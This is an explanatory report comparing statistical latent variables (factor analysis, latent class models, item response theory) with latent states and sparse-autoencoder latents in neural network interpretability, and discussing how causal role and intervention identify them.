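# What "latent" means in statistics and in neural network interpretability, and how causal role identifies a latent variable

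## Two uses of "latent" and the ideas needed to compare them

In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a researcher posits to explain why observed quantities vary together. In neural network research, "latent" usually refers to something inside the network that an engineer can record and change. Machine learning took the term from statistics, but the two meanings have since diverged enough that a statement can be true of one kind of latent and false of the other.

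Life satisfaction is a typical latent variable because no instrument measures it directly. In the questionnaire reproduced in *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), a person rates five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to between 5 and 35, and a total of 31 or more counts as extremely satisfied. The psychologist observes only the five ratings, and hypothesizes that people differ in life satisfaction and that these differences make their ratings rise and fall together.

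An engineer who studies a language model is in nearly the opposite position. She can print any number in the network, because it is a program, but she does not know which combinations of those numbers matter to what the network does next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how researchers can read the value of every parameter (the numbers that training fixes) and the response of every internal component to a given prompt, but adds that "these numbers don't add up to an explanation". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls a network's internal activity opaque to a human reader as long as it comes as lists of raw numbers.

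### Four uses of the word

In statistics, "latent" describes an unobserved cause. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, gives a deliberately minimal definition in which a variable is latent for any case where the sample contains no value of it. Temperature was therefore latent until someone built an accurate thermometer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the dependence on an observer explicit. They call something latent for an agent if the agent has no immediate access to it when making a decision. Their example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

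Their second example is closer to neural networks. A drone streams its laser distance measurements to a human operator. The operator sees every measurement but cannot interpret them, so the shapes of the objects around the drone remain latent for him although the measurements do not. The word "latent" is used for two different conditions, being unobserved and being uninterpreted.

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, mostly use "latent" for the uninterpreted kind. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) discusses "latent structures" in a language model's internal activity, and finds that the structures researchers have located differ substantially in how much they influence the output. A *latent state* in this sense is a part of the network's activity that carries a value later parts of the network can use. An engineer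 who knows where it is can record it on every input.

In a narrower use, "latent" refers to part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity of the network under study as a code in which most entries are zero. An *SAE latent* is one coordinate of that code. Researchers used to use "feature" for both the coordinate and the human concept it seemed to capture. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reserves "feature" for the concept and uses "latent" for the coordinate. In *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team explains that the distinction matters because whether a network represents a concept, in what format, and whether a particular SAE has a latent that describes it well are separate questions. Usage still varies. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "latent" for the learned direction that goes with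 a coordinate, while the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses it for that direction together with the part of the SAE that computes the coordinate. Under any of these definitions, an SAE latent is a product of the SAE, and showing that the network itself contains a matching latent state requires further evidence.

Finally, *latent* can have its everyday meaning, dormant. Philosophers discuss this idea in terms of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterizes by a stimulus condition and a manifestation. For example, a soluble substance dissolves when someone puts it into water. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses this sense when it calls a capability latent in a language model if prompting or changing the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire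 it. A dormant capability need not be the hidden cause of any pattern in data or be located in any one part of a network. The rest of this report does not use this sense.

### Covariance and conditional independence

Statisticians infer hidden variables from the way observed ones move together, and covariance is the basic measure of that. To compute it, take each person's deviation from the average on two quantities, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over people:

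Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) (Y − E[Y])],

where E stands for the average. Suppose three people rate two statements 2 and 1, 4 and 4, and 6 and 7. Both averages are 4. The deviations are −2 and −3 for the first person, zero for the second, and 2 and 3 for the third, so the products are 6, 0 and 6 and the covariance is 4. It is positive because people above average on one statement are also above average on the other. Correlation is the same quantity rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

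Two quantities are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity L if this holds among cases that share the same value of L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L).

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates the condition with repeated rolls of a die with an unknown bias. A run of sixes is a reason to expect another six, so the rolls are not independent. For someone who knows the bias, earlier rolls carry no further information about the next one, so the rolls are independent given the bias. The condition is called *local independence* when it is applied to *indicators*, the observed variables (such as questionnaire items) that a researcher takes to depend on a latent variable. Bollen lists local independence among the most common ways to define a latent variable.

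### Two hidden variables behind the same answers

Local independence constrains a hidden variable much less than one might expect. Imagine a very large survey with two yes-or-no questions, in which 41% of people say yes to both, 41% say no to both, and 9% give each of the two mixed patterns. Half the people say yes to each question, and 82% give matching answers. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the covariance between the answers is 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16.

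One researcher explains this with a hidden trait, contentment, which half the people have. Each answer is correct about the trait with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the model reproduces the survey exactly.

A colleague posits a different trait, also present in half the people, that fully determines the first answer and that the second answer reports correctly with probability 0.82. Local independence still holds, because the first answer cannot vary once the trait is fixed. The two researchers predict exactly the same percentages, but they disagree about individuals. If someone answers yes and then no, the first researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that this person is content, while the second is certain that the person has the trait. Wentworth and Lorell use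 the same construction in a proof. Given any two observed variables, a copy of one of them always satisfies local independence, so two agents can agree on every prediction about the data while their hidden variables differ.

Many other models lie between these two. Let a be twice the probability that the first answer is correct, minus one, so that a is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and define b in the same way for the second answer. The survey fixes only the product ab, at 0.64. The first researcher's model has a = 0.8 and b = 0.8, and the second's has a = 1 and b = 0.64, but any other pair of values up to 1 with the same product would fit the survey equally well.

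A set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart is an *equivalence class*. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, fixes its value. In the survey, the product ab is identifiable, but a and b separately are not. More respondents would only pin down the 82% more precisely. A third question would help if the same trait lies behind all three answers, because there would then be three products, which together determine all three accuracies. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) requires at least three indicators for the corresponding step in its analysis of the life satisfaction questionnaire. Even with three questions, the data cannot show which of the two groups should be labeled "content". Such ambiguities are usually harmless, so researchers call a variable identifiable *up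 to* a relabeling, a reordering or a change of scale.

### Observation and intervention

A third model, with no hidden trait, also fits the survey. In this model, people answer the first question at random and then repeat that answer 82% of the time because they want to appear consistent. This is plausible. Bollen discusses a questionnaire on morale and sense of belonging in which each response partly drives the next.

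An *intervention* could show that this model is wrong. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside and let the rest of the system respond. Suppose an experimenter can get a random group of people to answer yes to the first question, whatever they would otherwise have said.

| Model | Say yes to the second question after freely choosing yes to the first | Say yes to the second question after the experimenter imposes yes on the first |
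|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait, both answers 90% accurate | 82% | 50% |
| Hidden trait, first answer always accurate | 82% | 50% |
| First answer sways the second | 82% | 82% |

The observed figure would be 82% under all three models. The experiment distinguishes the model without a trait from the two with a hidden trait, because imposing an answer doesn't affect a trait that came before it. It can't distinguish the two hidden-trait models from each other. To do that, the researchers would need more indicators, or a way to measure or change the trait itself. Nobody has such a way for a trait like contentment.

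Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to neural networks in *Position*, using a language model's refusal to answer certain requests as their example. The network's internal activity at some layer may predict refusal very well, but this association could arise because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. If an engineer replaces only that activity and the refusal rate changes, she has evidence of an effect under the conditions she tested. She does not yet know whether she has found the only mechanism, or whether the effect will carry over to new prompts.

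### Activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A *direction* in that space is a set of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a single number.

An activation with entries (3, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8. The activation (1, 2.5) has the same reading, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6. If later layers respond to this weighted sum, someone who inspects the entries one at a time will miss what the two activations have in common. Single entries are also often poor units because individual neurons frequently respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and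 colleagues, 2026) reports. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that directions are better units. Its strong form covers all concepts a network represents. Barez and colleagues find substantial evidence against the strong form, but support for the weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for some concepts.

A complete record of activations does not determine which directions to use. The activation (3, 1) can also be written as the sum of its entries, 4, and their difference, 2. Anyone can recover the original entries from those two numbers, so neither version describes the data better. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder's code reconstructs its input, any reversible remixing of the code's coordinates can do so just as accurately, and a coordinate labeled "speech" in one solution may blend speech and music in another. The engineer therefore also faces an equivalence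 class, even though she can see every activation.

She can, however, intervene on the values she sees. Changing (3, 1) to (4, 2) raises the sum and leaves the difference at 2, while changing it to (4, 0) raises the difference and leaves the sum at 4. If the network's output changes after the first intervention but not the second, the output depends on the sum, at least on that input.

How much of the network a researcher can record also matters. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four noisy units with feedback to a simple chain that has identical input–output behavior. Recording one interior unit distinguishes the two at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, while recording all four units takes about four trials. If the recording omits one of the four, a range of possible reliabilities for that unit would produce exactly the same one-step record of the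 other three. The missing unit is then a latent variable in the statistician's sense, even though it is inside a neural network and could be recorded later.

Both senses can therefore apply to a single system. Suppose a language model fills in the life satisfaction questionnaire many times, each time in the role of a different person. Its five ratings covary, and a statistician posits one latent variable behind them. An engineer finds a direction in the network whose reading rises and falls with the total score. She may have found the statistician's variable. But the direction might accompany the ratings without affecting them, or five separate mechanisms might produce the ratings with no common cause. A natural way to tell whether a variable is latent in the statistical sense, the network sense, or both is to examine its *causal role*, meaning what affects it and what it affects. Whether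 that is enough depends on how much of the role each kind of researcher can test.

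## The statistical latent variable: an unobserved common cause

Factor analysis, the oldest of the methods now used to study latent variables, began with school marks. The English psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to know why pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. At a preparatory school he collected the pupils' standing in four subjects, a ranking of their musical ability, and their scores in pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he reported that all fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive. Surprisingly, musical ability correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination (0.40).

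The correlations also followed an order. Classics correlated more strongly with each of the remaining measures than French did, French more strongly than English, and English at least as strongly as mathematics. Spearman concluded that a "common fundamental Function" (or possibly a group of functions) produced all the correlations, and that the school subjects differed in how much they depended on it. He provisionally called it general intelligence and left open what sort of thing it was.

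### The one-factor model

In modern notation, Spearman's idea is one equation for each indicator:

X_i = λ_i η + ε_i.

X_i is a pupil's result on indicator i, for example French. η (eta) is the pupil's value on the latent variable, which factor analysts call a *factor*. The *loading* λ_i (lambda) is how much the expected result rises when η rises by one unit. ε_i (epsilon) contains everything else that affects the result. Bollen divides ε_i into a part specific to the indicator and random measurement error. A flair for French would belong to the first and a bad day to the second. X_i, η and ε_i vary between pupils, but λ_i is the same for all of them.

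*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) points out that this is an ordinary regression, except that the variable on the right-hand side is unobserved. Researchers therefore have to test what the equation implies for several indicators together, because they can't test it on any one alone.

To derive the implication, put every X_i and η on a standard scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This costs nothing in the case of η, which has no natural unit. Assume also that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with η and with one another. Then, for two different indicators,

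Cov(X_i, X_j) = E[(λ_i η + ε_i)(λ_j η + ε_j)]

= λ_i λ_j E[η²] + λ_i E[η ε_j] + λ_j E[η ε_i] + E[ε_i ε_j]

= λ_i λ_j.

The last three terms in the second line are zero by assumption, and E[η²] is the variance of η, which is 1. Since the covariance of standardized variables is their correlation, the correlation between any two indicators under the model is the product of their loadings. The same calculation for a single indicator gives 1 = λ_i² + Var(ε_i), so the squared loading is the share of the indicator's variance that the factor accounts for.

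The course notes *Factor Analysis* fit this model to Spearman's table. The loadings are 0.955 for Classics, 0.872 for French, 0.807 for English, 0.744 for mathematics, 0.689 for pitch discrimination and 0.655 for music. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the correlation Spearman observed and the second is the product of the two loadings.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
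|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 / 0.45 |

The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06. The model also explains the odd result that musical ability correlates more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination. Classics has the higher loading, so we don't need to assume a special link between it and music.

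The model could have failed to fit, because it uses six loadings to explain fifteen correlations, which leaves nine degrees of freedom. A test in the course notes finds no evidence of misfit (p = 0.98). But the school had only 33 pupils, and for the pitch correlations Spearman left out the eleven who were not taking music lessons. With so few pupils, the test would detect only large departures from the model. Spearman also mentions that marks from Columbia University followed his ordering only to a limited extent, which he attributed to students concentrating on the courses that suited their plans.

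He also found a case in his own school where one factor was not enough. Two Latin exercises, translation and grammar, correlated at 0.66, and two French exercises, prose and dictation, correlated at 0.71. The average correlation across the two languages was 0.59. If a single factor accounted for the correlations among all four exercises, and the two exercises in each language had equal loadings, the correlation would be λ_L² within Latin, λ_F² within French, and λ_L λ_F across languages. The correlation across languages divided by the square root of the product of the two within-language correlations should then be 1. Spearman obtained 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86. He inferred that the two Latin exercises shared something that the French ones did not, and vice versa. In the model's terms, the errors of the two Latin exercises are correlated, whereas the derivation assumed they were not.

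### Readers of two journals

Uncorrelated errors are a weak form of local independence because they rule out only linear association between indicators once the latent variable is held fixed, while the strong form rules out any association. Borsboom and colleagues treat local independence as the basic statistical idea of the field, where the task is to find latent variables that satisfy it for a given set of observed variables.

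The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated the strong form in 1968 with a survey of 1,000 people about two journals, A and B.

| | Read both | Read only A | Read only B | Read neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 | 1,000 |
| High education | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 | 500 |
| Low education | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 | 500 |

In the whole sample, 260 (52%) of the 500 people who read A also read B. Of the 500 who do not read A, only 140 (28%) read B. Knowing whether a person reads A therefore helps predict whether they read B.

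This advantage disappears within each education group. Among highly educated people, 60% of those who read A also read B (240 of 400), as do 60% of those who do not read A (60 of 100). In the other group, the figure is 20% both for readers of A (20 of 100) and for non-readers (80 of 400). Once a person's education is known, knowing whether they read A does not help predict whether they read B.

The association in the full table comes entirely from mixing the two groups. With reading counted as 1 and not reading as 0, the covariance over all 1,000 people is 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. Among highly educated people, 80% read A and 60% read B, which are 0.3 and 0.2 above the overall averages. The other group falls below the averages by the same amounts. The product of the deviations is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in both groups, which is the whole covariance. These deviations correspond to the loadings in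 the one-factor model.

Lazarsfeld and Henry's researcher knows everyone's education. If the survey had not asked about it, she would see only the first row. She could posit a hidden variable with two values to explain that row, but she could not recover the lower rows from the first row alone, as with the two-question survey on contentment. The arithmetic also does not establish that education causes people to read either journal.

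### Classes, traits and changing states

A latent variable can be categorical or continuous, and it may or may not change. *Measurement, Causation and Local Independence in Latent Variable Models* describes how combining the types of latent variable with the types of indicator produces the different models in use.

In a *latent class* model the hidden variable is a category. UCLA's *Latent Class Analysis* gives the example of a researcher who thinks that adults are either abstainers, social drinkers or alcoholics, cannot observe directly which type a person is, and relies on several indicators of drinking behavior. The model computes the probability of a set of answers separately for each class, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers, and then averages over the classes according to their size. For the two journals, with education as the class, the probability of reading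 both is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26,

as in the survey.

Lazarsfeld developed this approach from work for the US War Department during the Second World War. *Measurement and Prediction* (Stouffer, Guttman and colleagues, 1950) states his hypothesis that a set of latent classes alone accounts for the relations among the items of a test. The book also presents Louis Guttman's rival approach, which has no hidden variable. Guttman looked for questions whose answers fall into a strict order, such as "Are you taller than 150 cm?", "taller than 170 cm?" and "taller than 190 cm?". Anyone who says yes to a harder question also says yes to the easier ones, so the number of yeses determines which questions a person endorsed. Guttman could then define an attitude as the observed pattern of answers, while Lazarsfeld had to infer it. Answers to real attitude questions fit Guttman's pattern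 only approximately. Lazarsfeld's model allows for these deviations and includes the perfect Guttman scale as a limiting case.

A hidden variable that comes in degrees can also lie behind yes-or-no answers. Bollen considers the statement "I feel that I am as good as others". People agree with it to different degrees, but the questionnaire forces them to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Suppose that a person's degree of agreement is η + ε, and that she ticks "agree" when this sum exceeds a threshold κ_j for item j. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, the probability that she agrees is

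P_j(η) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − κ_j)).

This is the simplest model in *item response theory*, which test designers use for exam questions as well as attitudes. In an exam, η is the pupil's ability and κ_j is the difficulty of question j. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a pupil whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. By local independence, a pupil with η = 1 has a 0.73 × 0.50, or about 37%, chance of correctly answering both a question of difficulty 0 and a question of difficulty 1.

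A *hidden Markov model* lets the hidden variable change over time. In each period the system is in one of several states, the state determines the probabilities of what an observer sees, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose people answer the contentment survey every week, still with 90% accuracy, and a person's contentment stays the same from one week to the next with probability 0.9. The matching rate is then about 76% for answers a week apart and about 60% for answers five weeks apart. If contentment were a fixed trait, the rate would stay at 82% however far apart the answers were.

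Local independence takes a slightly different form here. Knowing whether someone was content in week 3 makes everything before that week independent of everything after it. Her answers in weeks 7 and 8 still depend on each other, however, because states persist from one week to the next. To make all her answers independent of one another, a researcher would have to hold the whole sequence of states fixed.

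### When the indicators make up the variable

In all of these models the latent variable comes first and the indicators respond to it. Psychologists call such a model *reflective*, because the indicators reflect the latent variable. In a *formative* model the dependence runs in the opposite direction. Socioeconomic status is the standard example. A person's income, schooling and neighborhood together make up their status, and someone who gets a raise thereby gains status. It would be strange to say that her status rose first and brought about the raise. The equation is accordingly turned around:

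η = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + … + w_k X_k + ζ,

where the w's are weights and ζ (zeta) covers any contributions that the researcher did not measure. When there are none, η is simply a weighted total of the indicators.

The two kinds of model make different demands on the data. Bollen gives the example of total time spent in social interaction, with time spent with friends, with family and with coworkers as its indicators. Someone who spends the evening with friends cannot also spend it at home with family, so the three amounts of time may well be negatively correlated with one another. They are still perfectly good components of the total. A one-factor model could not produce this pattern. The product of its three predicted correlations is

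(λ_1 λ_2)(λ_1 λ_3)(λ_2 λ_3) = (λ_1 λ_2 λ_3)²,

which cannot be negative, while the product of three negative correlations always is.

Removing an indicator also has different consequences. A psychologist who drops one of several good questions about self-esteem still measures the same trait, a little less precisely, but if she drops time with family from the total, she is left with a different quantity. Bollen warns that a researcher who gets the direction wrong may reach misleading conclusions, and reports that nearly all measurement in psychology assumes the reflective direction, usually implicitly. Positive correlations between indicators do not show which direction is right, since income and schooling are positively correlated too.

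### Why a principal component is a summary

Researchers often look for latent variables with *principal component analysis*, which is a different procedure from factor analysis although the output looks similar. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the observed variables that varies most from case to case, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. For two positively correlated standardized marks, it is

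C = (X_1 + X_2) / √2.

The component's variance is 1 plus the correlation between the two marks. Classics and French have a correlation of 0.83, so the component has a variance of 1.83 out of a total of 2, and a single number preserves more than 90% of the variation in both marks.

This makes C a very good summary, but it does not explain why the marks are correlated. Among pupils with the same value of C, and so the same total, one who did better in Classics than another must have done worse in French by exactly the same amount. The two marks therefore have a correlation of −1 within such a group, whereas a common cause that satisfied local independence would leave a correlation of 0. The calculation would also be the same if there were no common cause and French marks depended on Classics marks.

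Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, describes a principal component as a weighted sumscore, and its model as formative. A component depends on test scores as a total depends on its items, so it cannot have caused the scores. His main example is the "Big Five" personality traits. Principal component analyses of many personality tests often return five components, and some psychologists interpreted these as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. A group of them tested a model with five hidden causes using *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which factors affect which indicators. The model fitted badly, and they concluded that the method was unsuited to personality data. Borsboom thinks their mistake was to treat components as causes. The bad fit counts against the model they tested, and a different arrangement of hidden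 causes might still fit. But the five components do not support the causal claim, because principal component analysis would have returned components whatever had produced the scores.

### Bollen's definitions

Even among statisticians there is no single meaning of "latent variable". Bollen begins with three informal definitions, in which a latent variable is a hypothetical construct, something impossible to measure, or a device for reducing data. He objects that the second requires knowledge of the future, since nobody can rule out that a new instrument will one day measure the variable. He then compares four formal definitions:

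- *Local independence.* The variable accounts for all association among its indicators.
- *Expected value.* The variable is a person's *true score*, the average result she would get if she could take the same test over and over without earlier attempts affecting later ones.
- *Nondeterministic function.* No formula gives the exact value of the variable in terms of observed variables.
- *Sample realization.* This is Bollen's own minimal definition, under which a value missing from the sample is enough.

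These definitions are not equivalent. For example, a true score in French includes any lasting talent specific to French, so it differs from the factor that French shares with Classics. The table applies all four definitions to three variables: education in a version of the journal survey that did not ask about it, morale in the questionnaire where each answer partly causes the next, and the *disturbance* in a regression, such as the gap between a person's actual income and the income that a formula predicts from her schooling.

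| Definition | Unrecorded education | Morale, when answers affect each other | Regression disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local independence | Latent | Not latent | Not latent |
| Expected value | Not latent | Not latent | Not latent |
| Nondeterministic function | Latent | Latent | Not latent |
| Sample realization | Latent | Latent | Latent |

The disturbance fails the local independence definition because it affects only one observed variable, and that definition requires at least two. It fails the third definition because anyone who knew the true coefficients could compute it exactly from income and schooling.

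Education is a hard case because the researchers could easily have asked about it. Under the sample realization definition, education is latent in the survey that left the question out and observed in a second that included it, even if the same 1,000 people took both. "Latent" then describes the dataset rather than how education works. The local independence condition holds equally in both surveys because it does not depend on what was recorded. Taken literally, it would make education latent even when it is a column in the data.

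Suppose that journal A carries advertisements for journal B, and that some people start reading B because of them. Readers of A would then be more likely to read B even within each education group. Unrecorded education would no longer be a latent variable under the local independence definition, although its effect on reading would be unchanged, but it would still be latent under the sample realization definition. Bollen finds the corresponding result for morale counterintuitive, because whether morale is latent depends on whether the model includes effects between the questions. He concludes that no definition is right or wrong, and prefers his own because it covers the most cases. It also covers variables that explain no association, such as the disturbance.

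Recording an answer may not make a variable observed, either. *Latent variable theory* proposes that a variable is observed only if it completely determines the data, nothing else influences the data, and the data can take as many values as the variable can. A survey question about education fails this test if some people exaggerate their schooling, or if the form offers only two options when education has many levels. By these criteria hardly any variable in psychology is observed, and the paper recommends treating psychological variables as latent until someone proves otherwise.

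## Whether a statistical latent variable must exist, and what it causes

A well-fitting factor model does not show that anything in the world corresponds to the factor. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people each tossed several coins and the researcher scored the outcomes as answers to test questions. An item response model fit the scores perfectly, although there is no such thing as an ability to toss heads. Borsboom and colleagues still argue that a psychologist who uses such a model to measure people has to treat the latent variable as real. Even if they are right about what she must assume, it does not follow that a latent variable such as general intelligence exists.

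### Symbol, score and trait

Psychologists use "latent variable" for three different things. The *formal* latent is a symbol, such as the η in the one-factor equation. Anything statisticians derive about it is mathematics, so it holds whatever the world is like. The *operational* latent is a number that a psychologist calculates from a person's answers, usually a weighted total such as an IQ score. It is not hidden, and she could calculate it even for people who answered by tossing a coin. The *real* latent is the thing in the world that she wants to measure, such as intelligence itself.

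Psychologists treat the score as an estimate. They don't give a pupil an IQ test just to find the value of a parameter in a model, so the score must be an estimate of something else. A *realist* thinks this something exists whether or not anyone measures it. A *constructivist* thinks it is a product of the human mind, and an *operationalist* thinks there is nothing beyond the score. Borsboom and colleagues argue that only realism makes sense of what psychologists do with their models.

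### The argument for realism and the replies to it

Operationalism is the easiest alternative to attack. It holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, so two procedures measure two different things. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. On this view, the latent variable behind a and b is different from the one behind b and c, and it makes no sense to ask whether all three questions measure the same thing. Psychologists routinely ask this. They also use adaptive tests, in which a computer picks harder or easier questions depending on the answers so far. Testers compare people on one scale even though two people may see almost none of the same questions.

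An operationalist can reply by defining the latent variable as the score a person would get on the whole pool of questions from which the testers choose. The answers to a and b and the answers to b and c then give two estimates of that score, and an adaptive test is a quick way to predict it. But she still has to say which questions belong in the pool. For a realist, they are the questions whose answers the trait affects. The operationalist has to choose them by convention, or because they help to predict something she cares about, such as school results.

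An *instrumentalist* uses a model only for prediction and convenience. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, discuss a current version of this view, in which a factor is only a summary of the variance that the indicators share. They ask why someone who just wants a summary would keep the shared variance and discard the rest. For example, of two people answering a questionnaire on healthy eating, one may eat many vegetables because he has a large garden, and the other may eat little sugar because she has strict parents. Neither cause affects all the answers, so a factor model treats its effect as variance unique to one question. Yet both people do eat more healthily as a result. Discarding unique variance makes sense if the answers have a common cause and the researcher wants to measure it.

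Van Bork and colleagues similarly argue that a common cause would explain local independence, which a mere summary, such as a principal component, does not need. The instrumentalist's best reply is that what the questions share may predict new outcomes better than a total score, which also includes what is specific to each question. Where it does, she has a reason to use a factor model without believing in a common cause. Van Bork and colleagues accept that a psychologist can use g, the general intelligence factor, to predict success at school without deciding whether it exists.

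The possibility of error gives realists a better argument. Suppose that John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. She could be wrong, and the model lets her calculate how often such mistakes happen. If Jane's true position is half a unit above John's, and each score is the true position plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, John will outscore Jane about 24% of the time. Borsboom and colleagues argue that if the psychologist can be wrong, "there must be something to be wrong about". They say the same about estimating a loading or any other parameter, because statisticians define the error of an estimate as its distance from the true value. Bayesians also assume that a true value exists, because they spread a total probability of 1 over a parameter's possible values, which means they are certain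 that one of those values is correct.

Peterson replies in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* that the ability need only be possible. An astronomer can calculate where an unseen planet would be, and how far off the calculation might be, without being sure the planet exists. Similarly, the 24% is the rate of mistakes if the trait exists and the model describes it correctly. This seems right for a researcher exploring a hypothesis, but less convincing for a school that admits John instead of Jane because he is more intelligent. The school has to assume that both conditions hold, or else say that it was only predicting exam results.

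Borsboom and colleagues also argue that choosing a reflective model over a formative one implies realism about the latent variable. Psychologists who study dominance ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader", and assume that dominant people agree because they are dominant. If dominance were just a summary of the answers, a formative model would be more natural.

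According to Peterson, the philosopher S. B. Hood accepts only part of this. Hood thinks a psychologist can choose a reflective model as a hypothesis and remain agnostic about the trait, but that testing the hypothesis would be pointless unless evidence could, at least in principle, justify belief in unobservable things. Peterson thinks even this is too strong a requirement. He says the psychologist only needs to think that evidence can justify belief in the model's *empirical adequacy*, meaning its agreement with what people observe. He calls this position methodological empiricism and bases it on the work of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

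Peterson's main argument uses a questionnaire with twelve statements about work, such as "I feel competent at my job", which 1,200 people answered. The statements concern three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and good relationships. The usual rule for deciding which loadings are large enough to matter assigns four statements to each need. Another published rule counts smaller loadings too, and under it six statements depend on more than one need. A researcher who wants every statement to reflect a single need has to drop those six, which leaves two per need. Both models pass the standard tests. On one common index, where values should be at least 0.9, the twelve-statement model scores 0.946 and the six-statement model 0.998.

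Peterson considers the two models incompatible. He argues that if good fit justified believing a model is true, a researcher would be justified in believing both that the shorter model is true and that it is false. Believing that both models agree with the data involves no such contradiction. The researcher can then choose between them on practical grounds, for example because a short questionnaire saves time or because methodologists recommend at least three statements per factor.

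The example is weaker than it looks, because the two models can both be true. The longer model implies the shorter one, since dropping two statements per need from the longer model leaves the shorter model. They conflict only if the researcher adds that the dropped statements depend on several needs, or if factors with different indicators are therefore different things, which is close to the operationalist view. Hood could also deny that good fit is ever enough to justify belief, since he says only that justification is possible in principle, and it might require further evidence that favors one model. Peterson's general point still holds, because other pairs of models fit the same data equally well and do contradict each other.

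Borsboom and colleagues argue against the empiricist using two models that predict exactly the same data, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated latent variables. A statistician who estimates the correlation assumes that the second model is true. If "true" only means "agrees with the data", she is also assuming that the first model is true, so she is estimating a correlation between two variables while assuming that there is only one. An empiricist can reply that the correlation belongs to one way of describing the data. Two maps of the same country can show two roads crossing at different angles because they use different projections, and a person can use either map without asking which angle is real.

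This reply has a limitation, because the maps agree about where everything is, whereas two causal models that agree about all existing data can disagree about what would happen if someone intervened. Peterson counts any empirically adequate answer to a "why" question as an explanation, whether or not it describes what causes the test answers. A psychologist who wants to know what would raise a pupil's scores needs more than empirical adequacy. The realist argument is therefore hard to escape for those who use a factor model to make causal claims, though it does not require every user of the model to believe in the factor.

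### Causes between people and within them

Even if the latent variable is real, "intelligence causes test scores" can mean two things. Suppose John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and the probability of a correct answer to "2 + 2 = …" at his level is 0.70. This could mean that John himself has a 70% chance of getting it right each time. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level always get it right and the other 30% never do. If many people each take the test once, the data will be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a psychologist would have to ask John the same question repeatedly and wipe his memory after each attempt.

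Borsboom and colleagues think the model can support a causal claim about differences between people. Groups with different positions on the latent variable have different average scores, the difference in position comes before the difference in scores, and the scores would not differ if the positions did not. They do not think the model supports a causal claim about one person, such as that John's position caused his answers, because in a standard model each person's position is fixed and so cannot vary together with anything else.

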